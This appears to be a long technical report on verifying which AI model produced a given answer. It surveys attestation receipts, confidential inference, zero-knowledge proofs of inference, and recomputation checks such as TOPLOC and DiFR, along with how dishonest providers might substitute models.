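*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for the signed statement that accompanies an answer. Each receipt covers one request, and the serving program signs it with a key it uses for nothing else. One signature covers every claim in the receipt, but a reader can check some claims much better than others.

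| In the receipt | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|
| The model's name and version | No check is possible, because the operator picks the text |
| A hash of the model's files | Compare it with a hash that the developer has published |
| Hashes of the question and answer | Hash the saved question and answer |
| The machine's measurements | Compare them with the attestation document |
| A hash of the attestation document | Obtain the document and hash it |
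| The time of the answer | No check is possible, because the program reads it from its own clock |
| A nonce, if the request included one | Only the party that supplied it can confirm it |

The signature on its own shows only that somebody with the key made these claims. To conclude that an attested machine made them, the reader has to do more work:

1. Obtain the attestation document and verify the hardware vendor's signature on it.
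2. Confirm that the document contains the key that signed the receipt. Otherwise an attacker could sign with any key and point to a genuine document from another machine.
3. Confirm that the measurements in the receipt match those in the document, and that the receipt hasn't left out the ones that identify the serving program.
4. Compare the measurements with reference values, and reject machines in debug mode or with outdated firmware.
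5. Check a nonce, or keep a list of receipts already seen, to catch reused ones.

Tsyrulnikov says that a verifier who skips these checks must not claim that the answer came from a trusted execution environment.

If the evaluator had tested an open-weight model on 30 May and kept a receipt for every answer, a reader in October could confirm that the transcripts were unedited and that the hash belonged to the right model. The date would be harder to establish, because only the person who issued the nonce could use it to date a receipt, and the program could have put any time in the receipt. The evaluator would need to have placed the receipts in a public log that day. Even then, the reader couldn't tell from the log whether the evaluator had kept some receipts back.

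The receipt is also better evidence of which model was stored than of how the answer was calculated. A program could hash M's published files and then quantize the weights in memory, and the hash would still be correct. The receipt doesn't record the temperature or other sampling settings either. Tsyrulnikov lists these as candidates for a later version, but warns that they would only be self-reported by the program.

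Publishing receipts can reveal answers the evaluator meant to keep private. If the model answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, anyone can hash A, B, C and D and see which hash matches the receipt. Mixing a secret random value into each hash would prevent this, but readers would then need the secret to check the answer.

It is too early to rely on the format. The July 2026 version is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted, and it expires on 6 January 2027. It covers only the main processor and does not show whether a GPU was protected. Tsyrulnikov's company, Cyntrisec, has written software for the format, which it describes as a demonstration. The software carries out the full set of checks only for Nitro Enclaves, the platform on which Llama produced fewer than two tokens a second. On its other platforms, including Intel's TDX, the receipts currently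 count only as a signed log.

### Keeping the weights secret and proving which weights ran

AI companies want attested machines to protect their weights from theft and their customers' data from prying. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a reference design for doing both, but doesn't present it as a service that customers can use.

As with AWS's KMS, a key service releases the key to the encrypted weights only to a protected program that passes attestation. The key service therefore verifies the attestation on behalf of the model's owner. Users can also verify it themselves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, users who don't do so must trust the model's owner as well as the cloud provider.

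The design protects weights well, but it doesn't automatically show a user which weights ran. The protected program is a general loader that can run many models and contains nothing specific to any of them. A user who checks its measurement can confirm that the approved loader is running, but not whether it is running M or a cheaper model from the same family.

The key service's records are better evidence. If a key opens only M's weights, a record of the key's release shows that an approved loader could decrypt M at that time. But the record belongs to whoever runs the key service, and the loader might hold keys to several models. More directly, the loader could hash whatever it decrypts and add the hash to its attestation. The same loader could still load different models, and the hash wouldn't reveal the weights.

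Users and key services should also keep their reference values up to date. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start an old version of the loader with a known flaw. Its attestation would be genuine, so a key service that still accepted that version would release the key.

Schnabl and colleagues compare their system to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for private AI in the cloud, because anyone can inspect the software environment in both. This is an advantage over a closed service, but it would show Apple's users which model answered only if Apple's measurements include the weights. The comparison doesn't establish whether they do.

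### Does Bedrock give customers its attestation?

Our evaluator sent its requests to the bedrock-mantle endpoint, which AWS (2026) says is powered by a new inference engine called Mantle. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) explains how AWS secures it. The machines have no remote login tools, so AWS staff cannot sign in to them or read prompts and answers. AWS must sign and verify every software update before deploying it. The services that handle weights and run models also have signed NitroTPM measurements.

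So AWS probably had attestation for the machine that answered the evaluator on 30 May, but the post doesn't describe any way for a Bedrock customer to receive it. It mentions only attestation that customers can get for their own EC2 machines, which wouldn't have covered the machine running Opus 4.7.

AWS also doesn't say that Mantle's measurements include the weights. A service can handle weights without anyone measuring them, as the general loader shows. Anthropic may not be able to help either, because it has no access to those machines. It could still insist on checking an attestation before it releases a key to its weights, as in its own design, but AWS's post doesn't mention such a check.

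Even a measurement that covered the weights might not be enough. In AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, security chief Amy Herzog writes that Claude Fable 5 automatically falls back to Opus 4.8 when its guardrails are triggered. That conflicts with Anthropic's documentation, which is probably the better guide because it is much more technically detailed. If Herzog is right, though, an honest Bedrock system would hold both models, and a measurement that included both hashes would match no matter which one answered. Only a signed statement about the individual answer could show which model produced it.

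Mantle's privacy promise also has an exception. Fröhlich and Söldner report in *AWS Sovereign Cloud* that AWS promises its operating staff can never view inputs and outputs. Securosis (2026) describes an account-wide setting on the bedrock-mantle endpoint that shares prompts and outputs with Anthropic for 30 days, with human review of anything flagged. The setting applies to particular models, and the customer has to switch it on.

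Securosis criticises AWS for introducing this setting without warning, but an evaluator might find it useful. A second company, Anthropic, would hold a copy of the questions and answers, which could support premise 3 if the evaluator later had to defend its transcripts. The copy would add little support for premise 2, because Anthropic would not observe the machine that produced the text. Securosis wrote about the setting on 10 June, so it was probably introduced too late for the tests of 30 May.

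### A verified gateway with an unverified model behind it

Commercial services often put a gateway between their customers and the GPUs to check accounts, count tokens and route requests. Attesting the gateway is useful, but the model runs on the GPUs behind it.

In August 2026, Bednar, in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, examined this arrangement at Venice, which sells access to AI models and offers encrypted inference as one of its options. Bednar wrote a program for connecting to that option, so the account is well informed though not entirely disinterested. A prompt travels as follows:

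1. Bednar's program encrypts the prompt on the user's computer, with a key from the gateway's Intel TDX attestation.
2. The gateway, which a company called Phala operates, decrypts the prompt inside a TEE.
3. The gateway checks the attestation of the next machine, a router, and sends it the prompt over a connection tied to that attestation.
4. The router forwards the prompt to a machine with GPUs, which runs the model.

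The user directly verifies only the gateway and relies on the gateway's code to verify the router. This works in principle because, if the user has verified that code and it refuses to send prompts to a machine that fails its check, an answer is indirect evidence that the router passed.

Bednar found that the gateway recorded the result of this check on Venice's route but didn't enforce it. If someone replaced the router with an unprotected computer, the gateway would record the failure and send the prompt anyway. The user's own check of the gateway would still succeed, because the gateway would be running the same software as before.

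The evidence about the gateway also had weaknesses. The gateway built its program partly from stored files each time it started, so there was no fixed program whose hash a user could compare. Its operator might also have been able to add a login key that gave full control, and the attestation didn't show whether anyone had.

The most serious problem for an evaluator is that the measured claims did not cover the serving software or the weights. Even if every machine in the chain had passed its check, Venice could have loaded a smaller model on the last machine. The user would have had good evidence that the prompt stayed private, but the attestation would have given no evidence of which model processed it.

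Bednar still considers the service better than an ordinary promise not to keep prompts, which is fair if privacy is the goal. But an evaluator needs the provider to supply a hash of the weights from the machine that ran the model, and a gateway that refuses to use any machine that fails its check. According to Bednar, Andrew Miller runs a public dashboard that tests about twenty such providers every day and compares what their attestations prove with what the companies claim. An evaluator can use it for some of the research before choosing a service.

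## Can the computation be proved mathematically?

The computation can be proved for some open-weight models, although proving an answer currently takes roughly 40 to 90 times as long as computing it. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which is a short value that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it then sends a proof that the committed model gives that answer to the question. The reader can check the proof with ordinary software, without seeing the weights. Unlike attestation, this doesn't require trusting a chip maker or whoever guards the server.

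If our evaluator had received such proofs on 30 May, a reader could check them in October without asking AWS or Anthropic for anything.

### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found in the 1970s that checking such a product is much cheaper than computing it. Suppose a provider claims that A × B = C, where

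A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]], B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]], C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

Each inner bracket is a row. Each entry of C combines a row of A with a column of B, so the last entry is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50. To check all four entries at once, the verifier picks a list of numbers r, such as (1, 1), and multiplies both sides by it:

- B × r = (11, 15), and A × (11, 15) = (41, 93).
- C × r = (41, 93).

The two sides match. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, C × r would be (41, 94), and the check would fail. But with r = (1, 0), the check would miss the error, because r multiplies the second column of C by zero and both sides equal (19, 43).

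For two matrices of 4,096 rows and columns, the full product takes about 69 billion multiplications and the check takes about 50 million.

The verifier has to choose r at random after the provider has committed to C, since a provider that knew r could choose errors that cancel out. In the example, the false 51 shifts the result by the second number in r, so the check misses it only if that number is 0. The chance of that is one in two if the verifier picks each number from {0, 1}, and one in two billion if it picks from two billion values. The chance of a miss is no higher for any other false C, because once the other numbers in r are set, at most one value of the number that multiplies a wrong entry can make the errors in that row cancel.

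Proof systems do this arithmetic in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime and every result is the remainder after dividing by p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 = 13. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system for language models in which p is 2,130,706,433. The system draws its random choices from a larger field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so it is practically impossible for a check to miss an error by chance.

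### From one multiplication to a whole model

Freivalds' check requires the verifier to have all three matrices, and in a language model one of them contains the weights. The sum-check protocol avoids this requirement by reducing a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point.

Take the entry 50 = 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. The function a(x) = 3 + x gives 3 at x = 0 and 4 at x = 1, and b(x) = 6 + 2x gives 6 and 8. The protocol then works like this:

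1. The prover sends g(x) = a(x) × b(x) = 18 + 12x + 2x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50.
3. The verifier picks a random x, say 5, and computes g(5) = 128.
4. The verifier obtains a(5) = 8 and b(5) = 16, and checks that 8 × 16 = 128.

A prover that claims 51 has to send a different formula, such as 18 + 13x + 2x². This formula passes step 2, but at x = 5 it gives 133 instead of 128. Two different formulas of this kind agree for at most two values of x, so a random x from a large field almost always exposes the false one.

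Each round halves the number of terms in the sum, so 4,096 terms take 12 rounds. The verifier also starts from a random mixture of all the entries in C instead of a single entry, for the same reason that Freivalds' check uses a random r.

In step 4, the prover sends the verifier the value for the weights, with a short proof that it matches the published commitment. The other value is for the previous layer's output, so it becomes the next claim to prove. The verifier works backwards through the layers, from the model's answer back to the question, which the verifier already has.

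Some steps in a language model aren't sums of products. Softmax, for instance, turns scores into proportions with an exponential function. For these steps, the designers publish a table of inputs and correct outputs, and the prover shows that every pair it used is in the table. If outputs are in units of 1/1,024, the entry for e⁻¹ is 377, and a prover that used 378 would fail the check. Solberg's proof for a text of 4,096 tokens makes about 108 billion lookups.

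In a finite field with p = 97, a prover could pass off 13 as the sum of 60 and 50, because the check can't distinguish 13 from 110. Sable therefore limits the size of every number so that none can exceed p and wrap around.

In practice, the prover replaces each of the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything it has sent so far, which turns the 12-round exchange into a file that anyone can check later. A dishonest prover can then keep retrying in private until it gets a hash that lets a false proof pass, so each attempt must have a tiny chance of success. Solberg puts that chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable.

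### The model has to become an integer model

A proof needs every step to have exactly one correct result. Models normally use floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so their sums can depend on the order of addition. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they process together.

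The usual solution is to convert the model to whole numbers and serve that version to customers, but this changes the model's answers. Solberg converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with about 32 billion parameters, and found that the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the 16-bit model's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. On two Qwen3 models, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test fell by at most 1.7 percentage points. The style of one model's answers also changed, with 527 of its 1,319 answers on the mathematics test opening with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 92 for the 16-bit version.

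An evaluator with such proofs should therefore say that it tested the integer version, just as it should for a 4-bit copy.

The conversion also makes it very hard to prove old answers. Suppose Anthropic made an integer version of Opus 4.7 today and tried to prove its answers from 30 May. If the two versions agreed on 86.3% of tokens and their mismatches were independent, even a 20-token answer would match in full only about 5% of the time. The proof would usually fail even if Bedrock had run Opus 4.7.

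### What a proof costs

In 2024, a system called zkLLM proved inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. The "zk" stands for zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. *DiFR* (2025) gives a time of 803 seconds for proving one pass through a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days. That estimate assumes a separate proof for every token. Once the answer exists, a prover can run the model over the whole text in one pass and prove all the tokens together, as Sable does.

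Qu, Sun and colleagues later designed *zkGPT*, a zero-knowledge proof that needs no exchange with the verifier. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer separately and links the layers with hashes, so that many machines can work at once. Anthropic built FlashProve, which hides the weights, and demonstrated it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token.

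The table gives the main published figures. It is not a ranking, because the models, the hardware and even the claims proved are different.

| System | Model and text | Proving time | Proof size | Time to verify | Hardware | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B, one inference | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | One RTX 3090 | Anchuri and colleagues |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2-7B, one token | 2,646 s | – | – | – | *DiFR* |
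| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 s | – | – | A CPU | Solberg |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s | 18.8 MB per request | – | One H100 | Solberg |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s | One RTX PRO 6000; one CPU core to verify | Solberg |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B, 16,384 tokens | 397.5 s | 345.7 MiB | 40.2 s | The same | Solberg |

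The first row comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* by Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), who timed zkLLM on their own machine but took the proof size from the zkLLM paper. The FlashProve time is calculated from a reported speed of about 111 tokens per second.

FlashProve and Sable prove different things, although their results in the table are close. By default, a FlashProve proof checks one token, the model's top choice after a given text. An optional mode checks every token of a reply, but to a looser standard. Sable checks every token in the answer and whether the model stopped where it should have. But Sable doesn't hide the weights. Each proof reveals a few of them in encoded form, and about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct them all, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public. Solberg has a competing system to promote,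 but also credits FlashProve with smaller proofs and a computer-verified protocol.

These requirements are reasonable for an audit. If an evaluator ran 500 tests of 4,096 tokens each on Qwen2.5-32B, Sable would need about 13 hours on one GPU to prove them. This would cost $32 by Solberg's estimate of 6.4 cents per proof. The proofs would fill about 66 GiB, and a reader could verify them all on one processor core in under three hours.

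Proofs are much harder to justify for a provider's everyday traffic. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as its own software takes to compute it, and about 90 times as long as a standard 8-bit set-up would take. *FlashProve-Next* puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time a standard set-up needs to read the prompt. A provider with 1,000 busy GPUs would need tens of thousands more to prove everything. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes DeepProve, another proof system, as early-stage infrastructure and not a replacement for ordinary serving.

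Some larger claims need more evidence. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports proofs for a sample of the layers in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but that result comes from a single run. In August 2026 the company Attestable announced that it had made zero-knowledge proofs practical. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the company labels its benchmarks as alpha results on one H100, and lists a 16K-token window and the conversion of matrix multiplications to whole numbers as temporary limitations.

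### A much cheaper test with a weaker guarantee

In March 2026, Anchuri and colleagues published a protocol that checks one random path through the model instead of proving every step. This avoids most of the computation that a full proof would need.

A neural network consists of layers of neurons, and each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before it. The protocol has five steps:

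1. Someone trustworthy publishes a commitment to the model's weights at the end of training.
2. The provider runs the model, saves every activation, and sends the answer together with a commitment to all the activations. The commitment is the root of a tree of hashes, like the one in a public log.
3. The verifier sends a random number, which selects one neuron in the last layer, one neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the question.
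4. For each neuron on the path, the provider reveals its activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, with hashes to show that they match the two commitments.
5. The verifier recomputes each neuron on the path.

Suppose a neuron has the weights 2 and −1, and the two neurons that feed into it have the activations 3 and 4. Its own activation should be 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If the provider committed to 5, the check fails.

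Anchuri and colleagues first considered testing one neuron at random, but related models often have very similar activations in their early layers, so this test could easily miss a substitute. A full path always includes the late layers, where the differences are larger, and it ends at the question, which the provider can't change.

With Llama-2-7B on one RTX 3090, the provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the activations, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds on the same machine. Verification took 12.4 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The provider's proof was larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB, mainly because it contains actual activations and weights.

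The remaining guarantee, which they call other-model soundness, is that the verifier can detect a provider that runs a substantially different model and submits that model's real activations. This assumes that models with different answers also have different activations, and that a random path finds the difference. The evidence for both assumptions is experimental. Between the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B, the average difference grew from about 0.01 in the first block of layers to 0.27 in the last, and every path they tested showed differences. This is encouraging because the two versions are closely related, but the test used only 25 short texts, and a lightly quantized copy of the chat model might be even closer to the original.

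They also tried to cheat by running the wrong model and then searching for activations that would pass against the right model's weights. Across about 3.5 million paths, no attempt came close to passing. They tested only the attacks they thought of, so the results don't show whether the protocol is secure against every possible attack on a language model.

They do identify one definite weakness. If a provider falsifies one neuron in a layer of N, each path has a 1/N chance of going through that neuron, and the provider escapes detection if none does. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the verifier would need about 12,300 paths for a 95% chance of finding it. At 3.4 MB per path, with no savings from overlap, that comes to about 42 GB. The whole model takes up 14 GB in 16-bit form, so downloading and rerunning it would be easier.

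This is still a useful test for a provider that routinely substitutes cheaper models. If each check had only a 1% chance of detecting the substitution, 300 checks would detect it 95% of the time, and a provider that faces a large penalty might not take the risk. The test in its current form is no use for Opus 4.7, because every check reveals some of the weights.

*FlashProve-Next* is a compromise between the two approaches. It leaves the provider's floating-point serving unchanged, picks random pieces of the computation afterwards, and proves each one correct to within normal rounding. Its default of 315 samples is meant to catch a provider that gets half or more of the computation wrong, so just under half could be wrong every time without breaking the guarantee. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times the work. The design comes from one independent researcher,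 and the largest complete model for which it reports this kind of proof has 4 billion parameters, so it is a long way from a commercial service.

### What a valid proof leaves open

As with the hash in an attested audit, someone still has to establish that the commitment belongs to M. Anyone can recompute it for an open-weight model, but with a closed model the reader depends on the developer, who could commit to a cheaper model from the start and prove every answer correctly. Solberg adds that the reader must not get the commitment, the lookup tables or other constants from the server being checked. A server that could choose the tables could change the model without changing its weights.

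At temperature zero, the model always picks its most likely token, so the provider has no randomness to manipulate. At higher temperatures, a provider could generate 100 answers from 100 random seeds and send the one it likes best, with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by deriving the seed from a number that the customer supplies, along with the prompt and the commitment. FlashProve doesn't check how the provider sampled its tokens.

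Sable's solution assumes that the customer is honest. Here the customer is the evaluator, whose honesty readers doubt. The evaluator could try 100 numbers and publish the answer that best supports its report. To rule this out, the numbers should come from somebody else, or from a public source whose output nobody could predict when the evaluator fixed its questions.

The proof also covers only the computation inside the model. Sable starts from a list of tokens, so the reader needs the full list, including any system prompt, and has to convert the text to tokens independently. The proof doesn't cover a filter that changes the answer afterwards or a search engine that gives the model false information. If Fable declines a question and Opus answers it, a proof for Fable's weights can't cover that answer, so the provider would need a second proof for Opus.

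A proof doesn't establish where or when the computation took place either. *FlashProve-Next* states that the provider proves it has a valid record of the computation, whichever GPU produced it. That is enough for premise 2, that M answered, because it doesn't matter to the reader which machine did the arithmetic. The date of 30 May would still have to come from the audit log. For premise 3, the proofs would show that each published answer came from M, but the evaluator could still withhold some answers, as it could with signed receipts.

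## Can an auditor check by running part of the computation again?

An auditor can check this way if they have the model's weights and the provider has kept the right records. The auditor picks some requests at random, runs the model on them again and compares the results with what the provider recorded. This takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, because the provider serves the model almost as usual and the auditor repeats only a small sample.

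Repeating the computation is also faster than the original run, because the auditor already has the whole answer and can feed it through the model in one pass. *DiFR* reports that such a pass often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generation. *INTELLECT-2*, a 2025 report on a model trained partly on computers its developers didn't trust, reports that its checks are up to 100 times faster than generation.

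Outsiders can't rerun part of Claude Opus 4.7's computation because they don't have its weights, but an evaluator that tests an open-weight model can let any reader with a suitable GPU repeat its work.

### How many answers to check

Suppose that 1% of a provider's answers are false, meaning that they didn't come from M, and that a recomputation always exposes a false answer. Each random check has a 99% chance of landing on an honest answer, so the chance that 300 checks find at least one false answer is

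1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

For the same confidence, an auditor needs 29 checks if 10% of the answers are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are false. These numbers hardly change whether the provider served ten thousand answers or ten million. In the earlier example of a test on text alone, finding 1% substitution took about 390,000 answers. Recomputation needs far fewer because a single false answer can expose the provider.

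The provider must not know which answers the auditor will check until it has recorded all of its answers. Otherwise it could run M for those and a cheaper model for the rest. *INTELLECT-2* describes a scheme in which providers earn a reward for valid batches of answers and pay a penalty for invalid ones, so the threat of a random check gives them a reason to be honest every time.

The auditor also has to draw the sample from a complete list of requests. An audit log helps because a provider that supplied its own list could leave out requests it had answered with another model.

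Random checks are poor at finding rare cheating. If one answer in 10,000 is false, 300 random checks have about a 3% chance of finding a false one. A reader who cares about one particular answer, such as one that describes a serious security flaw, is better off asking the auditor to check it.

### Why the same model can give different answers

An honest provider would often fail the simplest check, which is to run the model again at temperature zero and see whether the answer is identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers when asked the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York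 City".

The cause is the rounding described earlier, which makes a sum depend on the order of addition. In 32-bit arithmetic,

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

Near 10⁸, the numbers that a 32-bit floating-point format can store are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸. Differences in rounding usually don't affect a language model's answer, but they can change which token the model outputs when two are almost tied, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

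The order varies with the batch size, which is the number of requests that a server processes together. The software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server was. The type of GPU and the version of the software also affect the order. Many people assumed that the order varied because the parts of a GPU finish their work at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this is mostly wrong, since a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result.

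### Making the results match exactly

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the main operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical, but the new software was considerably slower. One GPU took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers from a smaller Qwen3 model with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first version of the new software, and 42 seconds with an improved version.

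LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), published twelve days later, describes a repeatable mode based on the same idea for SGLang, a widely used serving program. The mode's average slowdown was 34.35%, compared with about 61.5% for the 42-second version, although the two groups timed different workloads. LMSYS still recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducible research. At the time, it didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token.

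The rival program vLLM now has a similar feature, but vLLM's *Batch Invariant Feature and Performance Optimization* lists testing on AMD chips as work still to do, along with support for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check.

The slowdown may not last. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for the batch-invariant software behind its V4 models, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026). The paper also puts the slowdown from Thinking Machines Lab's method at about 20%, but that figure covers only matrix multiplication.

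Cankaya proposes leaving the serving software as it is and recording the batch size. In tests on several families of open-weight models, the results matched to the last bit whenever the type of GPU, the software, the number format, the division of work among GPUs and the batch size were the same. The only exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. The text of the other requests in the batch never affected the results, so a provider could disclose the batch size without revealing other customers' prompts.

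The batch size can change while a model is writing, so the provider has to record it for each pass through the model. For the 356-token answer in AWS's sample entry, that would be roughly 356 small whole numbers. The fields that AWS documents for Bedrock's logs don't include the batch size.

The auditor doesn't need the same type of GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts every rounding decision of four NVIDIA chips, and checked it on a full pass through a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Such a program is presumably much slower than a GPU, so it suits occasional checks.

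Requiring an exact match leaves no margin of error for a cheat to exploit. Rounding can also reveal unreported work, because adding a secret request to a batch may change the last digits of everyone's results. But a secret request would sometimes leave no trace, because some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model read a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens.

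An auditor can also use recomputation to check a quantized file. If a company publishes a 4-bit copy of M, the copy's hash won't match the original's, but the auditor can quantize the original again and compare the two copies. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) tests this with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. One compiler setting made the copies identical on every platform tested, but as of September 2026 it wasn't the default.

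Without that setting, honest copies differ slightly, and a cheat could hide changes in 0.02–0.2% of the weights. In a model with 8 billion weights in this format, that is 1.6 million to 16 million weights. The company also has to publish a hash of the exact importance matrix it used, a set of statistics computed by running the model on sample text. An independent party couldn't recompute the matrix exactly on the processors tested.

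### TOPLOC: fingerprints of the model's internal values

If an exact match isn't practical, the auditor can accept small differences and look for large ones. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, do this with the activations in the model's last layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 of these for each token, which would take 8,192 bytes to store. TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. It works like this:

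1. After every 32 tokens, the provider finds the 128 largest activations and their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial that passes through those 128 points and saves its coefficients. The record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token.
3. The auditor runs the model on the saved text and finds the 128 largest activations for itself.
4. The auditor evaluates the polynomial at those positions and compares the results with its own activations.

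With two activations instead of 128, the polynomial is a straight line. If the largest activations are 5 at position 1 and 7 at position 2, the line is 3 + 2x, and the provider saves the numbers 3 and 2. An auditor who finds the largest activations at the same positions gets 5 and 7 from the line. If the provider had used another model, the auditor's largest activations might be at positions 4 and 9. The line gives 11 and 21 there, which almost certainly won't match the auditor's activations.

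Each stored number has an exponent, which sets its size, and a mantissa, which holds its digits. The auditor rejects the record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents are wrong, or if the mantissas differ too much. When Ong and colleagues changed only the GPUs or the software, at most 28 exponents were wrong, compared with at least 125 when they changed the model. Adding a system prompt, even a short instruction to praise tacos, produced at least 67 wrong exponents.

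TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after studying some of the same measurements, so it might well make errors on new models or machines. They also found only a small gap between honest 16-bit runs and 8-bit runs, and they expect slight changes to the prompt or a little extra training to be hard to detect.

A provider can also easily cheat by generating the answer with a small model, running M once over the finished text, and saving M's activations. The record will pass because M did produce those activations for that text. The provider still has to pay for one pass through M, but processing a finished text costs much less than generating it, as the auditor's own speed shows.

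### DiFR: checking the tokens themselves

*DiFR* closes this gap by also checking how each token was picked. Many serving programs pick a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor with the same seed can work out which token the provider should have picked.

Suppose M's scores for the next token are 5.00 for "Paris", 3.00 for "Lyon" and 1.00 for "Nice". The seed adds 0.10, 2.08 and 0.20, which gives totals of 5.10, 5.08 and 1.20, so the auditor expects "Paris". If the provider's answer has "Lyon", the gap between the totals is only 0.02, and rounding could explain it. If the answer has "Nice", the gap is 3.90, and something is wrong. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines that run the computation as claimed.

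This method is called Token-DiFR. The provider stores only the seed, and it can't use a cheaper model to write the text because the seed leaves almost no freedom in the choice of tokens. More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the auditor's exactly.

In tests on three open-weight models, Token-DiFR could tell 4-bit weights from 16-bit ones with as few as 300 tokens, scoring above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AWS's 356-token answer would be just long enough, so under good conditions this method can test a single answer. Subtler changes took more text. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's cache, which holds its intermediate results for earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

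The check did worse when the auditor had to allow for several types of GPU. For one of the three models, the check's standard score then couldn't reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0, or a fault that affected 1% of tokens. Another serving program, running the same model at full precision, differed from the reference about as much as a compressed cache did. The researchers let the user decide whether to accept such a difference.

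A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, as TOPLOC does. It multiplies them by a grid of random numbers that the provider and the auditor share. This reduces thousands of activations to a handful of values while roughly preserving the distance between two sets. Activation-DiFR can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. In the hardest comparison with TOPLOC, it needed 7.25 bytes per token, while TOPLOC needed 32.

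| Method | What the provider saves | Storage per token | What it detected in tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The largest activations | About 8 bytes | Other models, added system prompts, 16-bit arithmetic in place of 32-bit | Text written by another model, 8-bit arithmetic |
| Activation-DiFR | Random mixtures of activations | From under 1 byte to about 30 | 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache | Text written by another model |
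| Token-DiFR | The seed | None | 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, wrong seeds | Very small changes, if the honest machines vary |

Auditors can already use Token-DiFR to check open-weight models at temperature zero, where no seed is needed. But a cheating provider might use M only for those requests, so auditors also need to check ordinary traffic. That requires providers to accept seeds and explain how they use them.

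Like a mathematical proof, a successful check doesn't show who ran the model or when, so the evaluator would still need the audit log as evidence that it called the provider.

Model owners can also use these methods on their own services. *DiFR* cites a 2025 fault that stopped some Claude models from picking their most likely token. Regular checks against a copy of the model running on different software might have caught the fault sooner, if that software didn't have the same fault.

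*IMMACULATE* (2026) describes an approximate check that compares a model's token scores with those of the full-precision version. The paper tests it on models run in 8-bit arithmetic and on models replaced with a smaller one from the same family, such as Llama 3 8B in place of Llama 3 70B. It also treats overbilling for tokens as a special case of substitution.

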